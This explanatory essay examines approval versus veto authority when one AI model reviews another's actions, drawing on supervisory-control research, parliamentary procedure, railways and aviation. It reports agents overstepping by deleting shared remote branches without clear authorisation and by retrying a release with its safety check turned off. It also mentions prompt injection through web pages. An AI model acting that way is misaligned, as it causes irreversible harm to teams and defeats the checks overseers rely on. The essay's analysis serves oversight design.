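# Approval authority and veto authority for AI systems that supervise other AI systems

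## How one system supervises another

An AI system that supervises another can have approval authority, which means an action waits until the overseer agrees to it, or veto authority, which means the action goes ahead unless the overseer stops it. Both arrangements are older than AI, but the overseer may now be a machine. Pilots and industrial plant operators have worked under versions of them, and engineers have studied the results since the 1970s.

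Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log of agents that did more than anyone had asked of them. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Remote branches sit on a server that a whole team may share, while local ones sit on one person's computer. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model approves or blocks a command like this one before it runs. Anthropic's engineers say it would block the deletion because the request was vague, nobody could undo the result, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

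The agent's conduct was neither hostile nor strange. The default rules, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on a blog, list deleting remote branches as a destructive action, along with overwriting a project's shared history. But a user who had clearly asked for the remote branches to be deleted could fairly have complained if the command failed. The second model therefore has to determine how much the four-word instruction authorised.

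An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in a loop. The model produces a request, known as a tool call, such as to run a command, edit a file, or fetch a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Because the model can't carry out requests itself, an overseer can intervene before each one is carried out.

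Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A controlled test provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote, but neither fact easily explains so large a difference. In August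 2026, Anthropic made review by a model the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

The OpenAI paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of Codex, the company's coding agent, turned off its protections entirely to avoid approval prompts. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a programmer might do. Others approved commands they did not understand.

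Trębacz and colleagues argue against letting the main agent check itself, because training pushes it to finish the task and an approval boundary becomes one more obstacle to get past. A separate model can have the narrower job of deciding whether one action should run, and engineers can test it on that job alone. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations from the reviewing model, so that they can't sway its decision. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls.

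### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the older form of this arrangement human supervisory control. A person directs an automated system much as a manager directs staff, setting goals, receiving summaries and intervening occasionally. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with the idea, divides the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

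A robot arm from Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s illustrates the steps. To get a nut off a bolt, the operator first worked out a sequence of moves (planning). The operator then guided the arm through gripping the nut, giving it half a turn and pulling, and pressed a button to record each position (teaching). If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated the moves. While the program ran, the operator watched (monitoring), and could freeze everything with a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick (intervening). After a bad run, the operator could see what to change in the program (learning). In a longer version of the list, Sheridan adds an important step, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening.

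The laboratory's interest was the sea bed. Divers were close to the depths at which the work would kill them, and robots that could do it alone did not exist, so the practical course was to give the computer part of the job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of dividing it. Their table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

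1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
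8. The computer acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical in use, because the same computer may choose the same action and show the same message to the same person. But if that person is out of the room, the action never runs at level 5, while at level 6 it runs when the time is up.

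The condensed list also weakens level 6 by giving the human only a restricted time to veto, which may be too short. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that in the 1978 table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it." The paper also notes that Sheridan and Verplank broke each level into elementary functions, such as getting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. Although their scheme made the veto famous, it has no separate function for stopping an action.

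Johnson and colleagues also recovered the table's title, which limits it to "a single elemental decisive step." Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The limit matters for AI agents because one tool call is about the size of step the table was made for. A working session contains a great many calls, which may be handled differently, so it makes little sense to assign the whole session one level. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a restricted environment without review, and the other 720 waited for a ruling.

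*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) moves away from Sheridan's single scale by dividing what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They should first consider how each choice affects the performance of the people involved, then how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. In the case of the branches, the agent performed all four functions: it listed the branches, worked out which were old, decided to delete them and issued the command. An overseer with approval authority controls only whether the agent goes from deciding to acting, so it inherits any mistakes the agent made in acquiring or analysing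 the information.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, also separates task size, authority and resources, which the word "level" combines. An assistant told to get the boss to Los Angeles by Monday has a larger task, and so more freedom, than one told which website to book on. An assistant also has more freedom with the authority to hand over the tickets without clearing each choice, or with a bigger budget. A supervisor can set each of the three separately. Miller gives "approval" and "override" separate places on the scale of authority. Under override, the subordinate may carry on until the supervisor intervenes, but Miller warns that nobody can guarantee that the supervisor will intervene in time or that intervening will leave the system stable.

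### From the factory office to the cockpit

The idea behind the veto is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) lamented how often the head of a large business was "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he thought he must initial or stamp, believing that this kept him in touch with the business. Taylor recommended the reverse, which he called the exception principle. The manager should get only short comparative summaries, and an assistant should first go over even those and mark whatever departs from past averages or from the standard, whether unusually good or unusually bad.

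Taylor's manager read about work that others had already done, so he was not vetoing anything in the sense of level 6. He had more attention for larger questions but depended on his assistant, because an exception that the assistant failed to mark would probably never reach him. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces Taylor's exception principle into the supervisory control research of the mid-1970s. Engineers kept the distant supervisor and the condensed reports but replaced the assistant with a computer.

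Human-factors researchers still use the names that the two arrangements got in aviation, management by consent and management by exception. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, compared them in the early 1990s. Under management by consent, the automation works toward goals the pilots have set but needs their agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, for instance, would not start a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enabled it, and Billings knew of no earlier aircraft with consent built into its automation. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the flight requires, and does it unless the pilots object. Flight computers of the time already worked largely this way and could fly a whole programmed route.

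Billings worried about what exception management did to the crew. Long flights left pilots with almost nothing to do, and even good pilots get tired or start thinking about problems at home. Inventing chores to keep them awake would not work, because pilots resent such chores and find ways around them. Asking for their consent seemed a more promising way to keep them involved, but the consent had to be informed, and Billings thought researchers still had to find out how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. This concern was justified. Three and a half decades later, Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands put in front of them.

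### The dispute over the levels

By then Dekker and Woods had criticized the levels themselves, objecting that the list describes how far a supervisor may intervene but leaves out the thinking that goes into deciding whether to. They distinguish an anomaly, which is something odd in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is handling the process is not handling it well. Much of the literature had blurred the two. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. The failed check was an anomaly of a kind that programmers meet all the time. The exception concerned the agent's response, so an alarm triggered by failed checks would have gone off too early, before the agent retried.

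Making that judgment takes evidence, and the trouble may grow while the supervisor gathers it. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know whether the system was already correcting a fault or whether their own intervention would get in its way, so they often let the fault get worse. On paper they had full authority to step in, so their place on the list of levels would not have shown a designer why they held back.

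Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels of automation can be ranked from low to high. The scale puts presenting options at a low level and choosing among them at a higher one. But if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the machine that lists them may hold most of the power. They also object that the scale mixes reasoning, deciding and acting, treats teamwork as a series of separate turns, and gives designers little help in building systems.

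The other criticism of the levels is empirical. If they describe something real, a system's level should help predict how well people perform with it. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments, gave this idea some support. However, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that only four of those experiments used anyone other than students, and that in those four the correlation between level and outcome was zero on nearly every measure. Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator found no link between level and task performance or workload, though the operators' awareness of the situation did rise with the level of automation. These five experiments are weak evidence that the levels never predict anything, but they make it hard to rely on the levels in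 demanding work. Several airlines also wrote fixed levels into their policies and dropped them after some experience, because pilots combine automatic functions in ways that no single scale describes.

David Kaber, whose defence of the levels Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, concedes that the experimental results are inconsistent. He argues that the levels are convenient, that designers have nothing better, and that researchers should refine them before abandoning them. Carmakers and regulators, after all, adopted a similar scale for self-driving cars. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the approach has had some 65 years to mature, and that the lack of a replacement does not make a poor tool good. Their argument is stronger on prediction. Kaber's point about convenience still holds in a narrower sense, since levels 5 and 6 make clear who must approve an action for it to happen, or veto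 it to stop it.

### When the overseer is a machine

Nearly all of this research assumed that the supervisor was a person, but its vocabulary doesn't require that. Miller wrote of a "supervisor" and a "subordinate" and pointed out that the terms don't specify which of them is the human. In the case of the branches, the user still plans and teaches, in a single line of text, while a second model takes over monitoring and intervening.

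The terms used for human supervision apply to AI supervisors more easily than the evidence does. Some human supervisors failed because they got tired, bored or used to clicking yes, and a model may avoid those failures. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat throughout. Other failures came from the supervisor's position. The steelworkers could see only part of a process already in motion and had no clear sign of whether they needed to intervene. A reviewing model that receives a few messages and a list of commands also has a partial view. When Anthropic's engineers examined the dangerous actions that their model had let through, they found that in most cases it had identified the danger correctly but mistaken a loose remark by the user for permission. It is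 unclear how many of the known failures of supervision are specific to people and how many would affect any supervisor in the same position.

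## What separates approval from veto

Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list differ most plainly in what happens to an action when the person doesn't answer. Approval and veto authority are therefore most clearly defined by this outcome, called the default on silence. An overseer has approval authority over an action if the action doesn't run when the overseer is silent, and veto authority if it does.

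A simple test is what happens if the overseer crashes and nobody notices. The overseer had approval authority if the supervised agent's work stops, and a veto if it continues. The test is needed because people use the word "veto" loosely, for any power to say no. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that researchers need a veto over military uses of their work, and they count the boards that review medical research among the precedents. But those boards have approval authority, because a study that needs a board's agreement can't begin without it.

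The British Parliament uses both defaults. Ministers fill in the detail of many Acts through statutory instruments, and each Act sets how much control Parliament has over them. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument has no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament expressly approves it, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary practice. Negative instruments "have effect unless specifically rejected", according to UK Parliament's *Companion to Standing Orders*. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* puts the split at about 75% negative and 25% affirmative.

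### Five things the default leaves open

Approval and veto are defined by what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. Coverage, timing, burden of proof, finality and the existence of other routes can all vary without changing that default. The definitions therefore don't require an approver to check everything in advance and demand proof, or the holder of a veto to be an onlooker who steps in late, although the words suggest these roles.

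Timing is the difference people most often confuse with the default. The UK Parliament has a procedure for each combination of the two, which shows that they can vary independently.

| | Before the minister signs | After the minister signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Silence defeats the instrument** | Draft affirmative: the minister cannot sign until Parliament approves the draft | Made affirmative: the instrument takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days |
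| **Silence lets the instrument stand** | Draft negative: the minister must wait 40 days, and cannot sign if either House objects | Made negative: either House can annul the instrument, usually within 40 days |

Ministers used the made-affirmative procedure for the coronavirus lockdown regulations. People had to obey the rules before Parliament had approved them, but Parliament still held approval authority because the rules would have lapsed if it had done nothing. Under a convention that UK Parliament describes, most negative instruments should not take effect until at least 21 days after the government presents them. Parliament has 40 days to object, so an objection may come before anyone has had to obey the rules or some weeks after.

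The table also covers the veto window, in which an overseer has a fixed time to object. Three of the four boxes have a time limit, so a deadline alone doesn't show whether the overseer has approval or veto authority. A made-affirmative instrument lapses if it isn't approved in time, as Erskine May's *Time limits* explains. A draft negative instrument is level 6 with a very long time limit, because the minister may go ahead once 40 days have passed without an objection, under the section of the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 headed *Statutory Instruments of which drafts are to be laid before Parliament*.

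Coverage is the share of actions that reach the overseer. Some instruments become law without parliamentary procedure, including most of the orders that bring parts of an Act into force. Similarly, most of the actions in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot never reached OpenAI's reviewing model, but it had full approval authority over those that did.

When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A designer can put that burden on either the supervised agent or the reviewer, although approval might seem to require the agent to prove its case and a veto might seem to require the reviewer to prove harm. For example, a designer might instruct a reviewing model with approval authority to agree to anything that isn't plainly dangerous, or instruct one with a veto to stop anything it can't confirm is safe.

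Parliament asks for little proof before it approves an affirmative instrument. According to the Institute for Government, a committee of 16 to 18 MPs, usually not experts, debates the instrument, normally for well under the permitted 90 minutes. The committee typically agrees without a vote that it has "considered" the instrument, and the full House then decides without further debate. The Commons last failed to pass an affirmative instrument in 1978 and last annulled a negative one in 1979. These dates are poor evidence that the two procedures are equally weak, because the more significant instruments tend to get the affirmative procedure and a government that expects to lose may never bring the instrument forward. Still, an overseer can evidently hold approval authority for decades and rarely refuse.

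Finality depends on who can overrule the overseer. If a reviewing model blocks the deletion of some branches, its refusal might be final, or the user might be able to order the deletion anyway. Even a final refusal may have little effect if there is another way to get the same result. A bank clerk who refuses a transfer hasn't prevented it if the manager can post it from a different terminal.

### When the two powers give the same result

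If an overseer is never silent, the difference in the definitions seems to have nothing left to work on. One can turn this into an argument that approval and veto are equivalent, with four premises:

1. The overseer sees every action.
2. The overseer always answers before the action would take effect.
3. The overseer applies the same standard under both regimes, so it would approve exactly the actions that it would not veto.
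4. The supervised agent proposes the same actions under both regimes.

The agent's first action is the same under both regimes, and in each the overseer receives it and gives the same answer in time. The action runs under both regimes if the answer is yes and under neither if it is no. The agent is therefore in the same position when it makes its next proposal. The same reasoning applies to each proposal until the session ends, so the same actions run whichever power the overseer has.

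Real overseers rarely meet all four conditions. The argument is mainly useful as a checklist, because when approval and veto lead to different outcomes, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

**Seeing every action.** An action that the designers exempted from review runs under both approval and veto authority. The actions OpenAI exempted, for example, would have run just the same if its reviewing model had held a veto instead of approval authority. The two differ when a request should have reached the overseer but got lost on the way. Under approval authority, the agent waits for an answer, and someone eventually asks why the work has stopped. Under a veto, the action runs and nothing draws attention to the missed review. A veto holder may also have to notice an action for itself, whereas an agent that needs approval has a reason to submit its request.

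A slow approver holds up the work, but a slow veto holder may find that the action has already happened. Parliament protects itself against this to some extent, because its 40-day clock for objections stops during dissolution and prorogation, and whenever both Houses adjourn for more than four days. However, an MP objects by tabling a motion known as a prayer, and the government, whose instrument is being challenged, doesn't have to find time to debate it. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a prayer from the official Opposition will probably get a debate, while a backbencher's probably won't without the signatures of many other MPs. An objection can therefore go undebated until the 40 days run out, because the government, which is the supervised party, has some control over Parliament's timetable. Anyone who builds a veto window for an AI agent faces the same questions of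 whether the clock runs when the overseer is unavailable and whether the agent can influence how soon the overseer gets to look.

An undecided overseer has the same effect as a silent one. Suppose two engineers have identical doubts about deleting the old branches. The agent needs the first engineer's approval, and she may put off answering, so the branches stay. The second engineer can only veto the deletion, and he may not feel certain enough to use the veto, so the branches are deleted. Unless someone sets the burden of proof separately, it will tend to depend on what happens when the overseer doesn't respond. Designers can give an AI overseer the same written standard under either arrangement and require a yes or no every time, which would close much of this gap if the model applied the standard the same way in both.

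An agent may not propose the same actions under approval as it would under veto. If it must wait for each approval, it has a reason to ask less often or to pack more into one request. A supervised party may also get to choose which regime applies. Erskine May notes that the European Communities Act 1972 let the government decide whether certain instruments would follow the affirmative or the negative procedure. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 has similar provisions, but it lets Parliament scrutinise the decision to use the negative procedure. This safeguard makes sense because a minister with a free choice could use the negative procedure for the instruments most likely to cause trouble, which would then stand unless Parliament objected.

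An overseer may see a request and promptly refuse it, yet the same result may come about by a path the overseer doesn't watch. This possibility doesn't fit neatly under any one premise. It can occur under either approval or veto, so it reduces the value of both more than it distinguishes them.

### Who can make an action happen

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and Zhang (August 2026), sets out a method for analysing such routes. All three work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a Chinese security company. They separate nine kinds of authority that words like "authorised" tend to blur, including the power to propose an action, approve it, issue the command for it, veto it, and change the rules for later decisions.

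They write that veto is "not the negative form of approval", because earlier approvals may remain valid even when someone later in the process blocks the attempt. If a manager signs off a payment and the bank's fraud check then rejects it, the manager's approval still stands, and the payment could go through without a new one once the bank is satisfied. Refusing to approve is also not always a veto. Where a rule requires two approvals out of a possible three, one person's refusal doesn't stop the action if the other two approve. These cases don't contradict the equivalence argument, which deals with a single overseer whose approval is the only thing the action still needs.

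Wu and colleagues also insist that a veto is always relative to a path. It blocks the action only along the path the overseer controls, so whether it prevents the action altogether depends on what other paths exist. To find out, they ask which groups of parties could bring the action about. They write EA(X, a) to mean that the parties in group X can cause action a without a decision from anyone outside X. The group is minimal if every member is needed, meaning that EA(X, a) holds but EA(Y, a) fails for every smaller group Y within X.

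Their worked example is an appliance that produces digital signatures with a secret key. There are three parties:

- The command party prepares the signing request and sends it.
- The boundary party accepts or refuses the request, and runs the part of the machine that signs.
- The administrator can install maintenance software and produce a signature through that.

The ordinary route requires both the command party and the boundary party, while the maintenance route requires only the administrator. So there are two minimal groups that can produce a signature, {command, boundary} and {administrator}. The command party and the administrator could also produce one together, but they are not a minimal group because the administrator can do it alone. If the boundary party refuses, it blocks the ordinary route, but the administrator can still produce a signature through the maintenance route. Without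 the maintenance route, {command, boundary} would be the only minimal group, and every signature would require the boundary party's cooperation.

A diagram of the appliance would not necessarily show any of this, because the answer depends on who controls each part. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of an AI agent that transfers money, both with the same number of components. In the first, one party controls the agent, the policy check, the payment interface and the ledger connection, and is therefore a minimal group of one. In the second, someone independent controls the final check and the posting of the transfer, so the minimal group has two members.

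What counts as one party depends on the risk being considered. A coding agent and its reviewing model, both run by the same company, are a single party if the risk is that someone has taken over the company's systems. It may be reasonable to count them as two if the only concern is that the agent will misread an instruction.

The framework is less helpful for telling approval from veto. Wu and colleagues treat "acceptance or non-refusal" as one kind of contribution, so a party that must approve an action and a party that can only veto it can appear in the minimal groups in the same way. In their example, the appliance signs only after the boundary party accepts. Because silence prevents the signature, that party has approval authority, although they describe its refusal as a veto. Minimal groups show whose cooperation an action requires, but not what happens if one of those parties doesn't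 respond.

The method also does not test any real system. It has no experimental support, and an analyst who overlooks a maintenance route will get the wrong groups. The company did apply it to its own signing device. The ordinary route needed five parties, but replacing certificates reduced the number to three, and the paper leaves open whether the device as deployed has further routes that avoid its final check.

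### Trains, aircraft and half-finished work

A train on the European signalling system may move only while it has a movement authority. *Movement authority* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2023) defines this as permission to run to a specific location, and the *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (European Transport Workers' Federation, 2019) gives the target speed at that location as zero. If the signaller sends nothing more, the train stops at the end of its authority, so this looks like a clear case of approval.

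But the train may have far to travel before it reaches that point, and it needs no further approval on the way. A signaller who learns of a landslip on the line has to revoke the permission, which the agency covers in a separate entry, *Revocation of movement authority* (2023). The signaller thus has approval authority over the track beyond the limit and veto authority over the track before it. The longer the movement authority, the more the signaller acts as a veto holder. Approvals for AI agents work in the same way. Approval of one command expires almost immediately, while approval of a whole plan leaves the overseer with at most a veto over its steps. The OpenAI employees who allowed every command beginning with "python" had in effect given an approval with no limit.

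The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a harder case. It compares the jet's predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is about to happen, it prompts the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it takes the controls, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a training flight in which a student pilot blacked out during a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright, climbed and levelled off.

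Auto GCAS resembles an overseer with a veto over the pilot, because the pilot flies freely until the system intervenes. But it needs more than the power to stop the pilot's action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while someone works out what to do, so the system has to replace the pilot's action with its own. A veto is enough only where doing nothing is reasonably safe.

The pilot, in turn, has a veto over the rescue. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the manoeuvre needs no action from the pilot but that the pilot can override it. Had the designers given the pilot approval authority instead, the system would have waited for approval that an unconscious student could not give. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US aviation regulator, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) argue that the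 system must also work without human intervention in small civil aircraft, because the pilot may be disoriented, overloaded or incapacitated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

Engineers have treated who has the final say as a separate decision. Pilots insisted on having the last word over their aircraft, so the original test team let them override the system at all times. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing and conversations with other test pilots changed the team's attitude. LeClair and colleagues nevertheless want civil pilots to be able to disconnect the system and take manual control immediately, in case it activates by mistake.

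The machine must have strong grounds to intervene. Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. This restraint is practical, since LeClair and colleagues report that pilots often ignore or switch off needless collision warnings.

A power to stop something midway is also a veto, but only over what remains. For example, under the Statutory Instruments Act's section on *Statutory Instruments which are subject to annulment by resolution of either House*, nobody may take further steps under an instrument after the date of the resolution against it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues recommend splitting a long operation at each point where something consequential happens, and asking separately who could cause or prevent each part. They add that reversing a step later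 does not change the fact that it happened.

How much a midway stop achieves depends on when it comes and how widely it applies. On railways, an emergency stop order brakes a train with maximum force until it stands still. A radio alarm can halt many trains at once, but it typically covers more track than the danger does. Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) proposes letting the signaller cut back movement permissions within a chosen area instead. A train is usually safe once it stops, but software may not be. Halting an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records can leave half of them in the old database and half in the new, with neither database fit to use.

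## What happens when the overseer says nothing or is wrong

A wrong answer from the overseer has the same result under approval authority as under veto authority, but the results differ when the overseer never looks, as the last two rows of this table show.

| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer looks and says no** | The action doesn't run | False alarm: useful work stops |
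| **Overseer looks and lets it pass** | Miss: the harm happens | The work goes ahead |
| **Overseer with approval authority never looks** | The action doesn't run, by luck | Useful work waits |
| **Overseer with a veto never looks** | The harm happens | The work goes ahead, by luck |

If one action in 200 is harmful, an overseer who holds a veto and never looks still gets the right result 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to tell whether they are paying attention. An overseer with approval authority who never looks blocks every action, which is right only 0.5% of the time, and the people waiting will soon complain.

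### Misses against false alarms

Even when an overseer looks, it often has to judge from ambiguous evidence. Psychologists describe this problem with signal detection theory, which treats the judge as a detector with an adjustable threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a scowl, which may mean anger or only concentration. Angry people tend to scowl harder, but the two groups overlap, so anyone reading a face has to decide how intense a scowl must be before they assume anger. A lower threshold catches more of the angry people but misjudges more of those who are only concentrating.

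A reviewing model is in a similar position. Suppose it scores every command by how dangerous it looks. Harmful commands score higher on average, but a command to delete old branches looks much the same whether or not the user wanted it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both, engineers have to better separate the scores of harmful and harmless commands, perhaps by giving the model more information about the user's request.

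Theorists measure that separation with a quantity written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In the simplest case, where both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops, and F is the share of harmless ones it stops. z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An overseer that stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.28 − (−2.33), or about 3.6. Trębacz and colleagues measured rates close to these for OpenAI's reviewing model, on separate sets of actions.

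The same detector would give very different figures with its threshold elsewhere:

| Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 97.5% |

A developer who reports that a reviewer's catch rate has risen from 90% to 97.5% may therefore have only moved the threshold. The false-alarm rate is also needed to tell whether the reviewer has improved.

### Ten thousand actions

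Suppose a supervised agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. The overseer has authority over all of them but has time to examine only 80%, which it picks at random. It examines about 40 of the harmful actions and 7,960 of the harmless ones. It catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, so it stops 36 and misses 4. It wrongly stops 1% of the harmless actions it examines, or about 80. Nobody examines the other 2,000 actions, which include about 10 harmful ones.

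If the overseer has a veto, all 2,000 unexamined actions run. Ten of them are harmful, so together with the 4 harmful actions the overseer examined but missed, 14 harmful actions run. Under strict approval, where nothing runs until the overseer has examined it, the 2,000 actions wait and only the 4 misses do harm. But this also holds up 1,990 harmless actions, on top of the 80 stopped by false alarms.

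An overseer with approval authority may also approve the backlogged requests out of habit, without reading them. The 10 unexamined harmful actions then run, just as they would under veto authority.

| | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped or held |
|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | 14 | about 80 |
| **Strict approval** | 4 | about 2,070 |
| **Approval, with unexamined requests passed by habit** | 14 | about 80 |

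If an agent proposes N actions, a share p of them harmful, and the overseer examines a share e, changing from a veto to strict approval prevents N(1 − e)p harmful actions and delays N(1 − e)(1 − p) harmless ones. With 2,000 unexamined actions, 0.5% of them harmful, the change prevents 10 harmful actions and delays 1,990 harmless ones. A more accurate overseer is better under either regime, but its accuracy is no reason to prefer one regime to the other, because neither number depends on how well the overseer judges what it examines.

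The example also gives some idea of where to spend money on a veto. Of the 14 harmful actions that run, 10 do so because nobody examined them. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would reduce the 14 to about 10. Examining every action at the old catch rate would reduce it to 5, but would cause about 20 more false alarms.

### When to hold what nobody has examined

Whether 10 harmful actions are worth 1,990 delays depends on the cost of each. Let p be the share of unexamined actions that are harmful, L the loss from a harmful action that runs, and D the cost of holding a harmless one. Letting an unexamined action run has an expected cost of p × L. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Holding is cheaper when

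p × L > (1 − p) × D

or, dividing both sides by p × D, when L/D is greater than (1 − p)/p. In the example p is 10 in 2,000, or 0.005, and 0.995/0.005 is 199. A harmful action must therefore cost more than 199 times as much as a needless delay before strict approval is worth having. If a delay costs a programmer ten minutes, the harmful action has to cost more than 33 hours of work. Deleting a team's only copy of a month's work easily passes that test, while a mistake that someone can undo in an hour doesn't.

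Medicine has a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor who must decide without further tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Substituting L for B and D for H gives 1/(1 + 199), or 0.5%, the share of harmful actions in the example. The threshold can be low or high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

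The rule also applies to actions the overseer has examined, but the examination changes the probability. For the detector in the example, a threshold that stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones makes sense if L is about 30 times D. If L is 199 times D, the best threshold stops about 96% of harmful actions and 3.6% of harmless ones. A designer who holds every unexamined request but tells the reviewer to block only obvious dangers may therefore be giving the same harm two different weights. This can be reasonable, because a refusal may end the work while a hold only postpones it.

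A delay can do harm beyond the nuisance that D represents in the simple rule. If an agent is closing a security hole that intruders are already using, or restarting a hospital's booking system, D may be as large as L and probably grows by the hour. A designer therefore needs separate estimates of D for urgent and routine work. Delays and mistakes may also harm different people. In the case of the branches, a delay harms the user and a wrong deletion harms the whole team, which gives the user a reason to prefer the looser default.

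The other weak point is p, the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, because it can change. Someone may attack the agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, or the developer may replace the model with a newly trained version that makes different mistakes. If p rises from 0.5% to 10%, the break-even ratio falls from 199 to 9, and a default that was sensible can become too risky. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical rule assumes the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. An attack breaks that assumption because attackers choose very damaging actions, which raises L, the loss from a harmful action, along with p.

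Estimating p is also hard when harmful actions are rare. An operator who checks a random sample of 300 unexamined actions and finds nothing harmful can be about 95% confident only that p is below 1%. At 1%, the break-even ratio is 99. The unexamined actions also won't always resemble the examined ones. If the overseer examines the riskiest requests first, the remaining actions may include only one harmful action in 1,000, which raises the ratio to 999.

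The rule compares only holding an action with letting it run. A third option is to examine the action further, which is most valuable when the other two have equal expected losses. At that break-even point in the example, holding the action and running it each have an expected loss of 0.995 D. Examining it with the same 90% and 1% rates reduces the expected loss to about 0.11 D, not counting the resources the examination uses. A designer undecided between the two defaults should therefore be willing to use resources worth up to about 0.89 D on examination.

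### Trips and permissives

Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants and oil platforms also have to decide what silence means. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a tank with a pressure sensor. When the pressure passes a set limit, a controller signals a valve to close, which stops the flow. Engineers call this kind of shutdown a trip.

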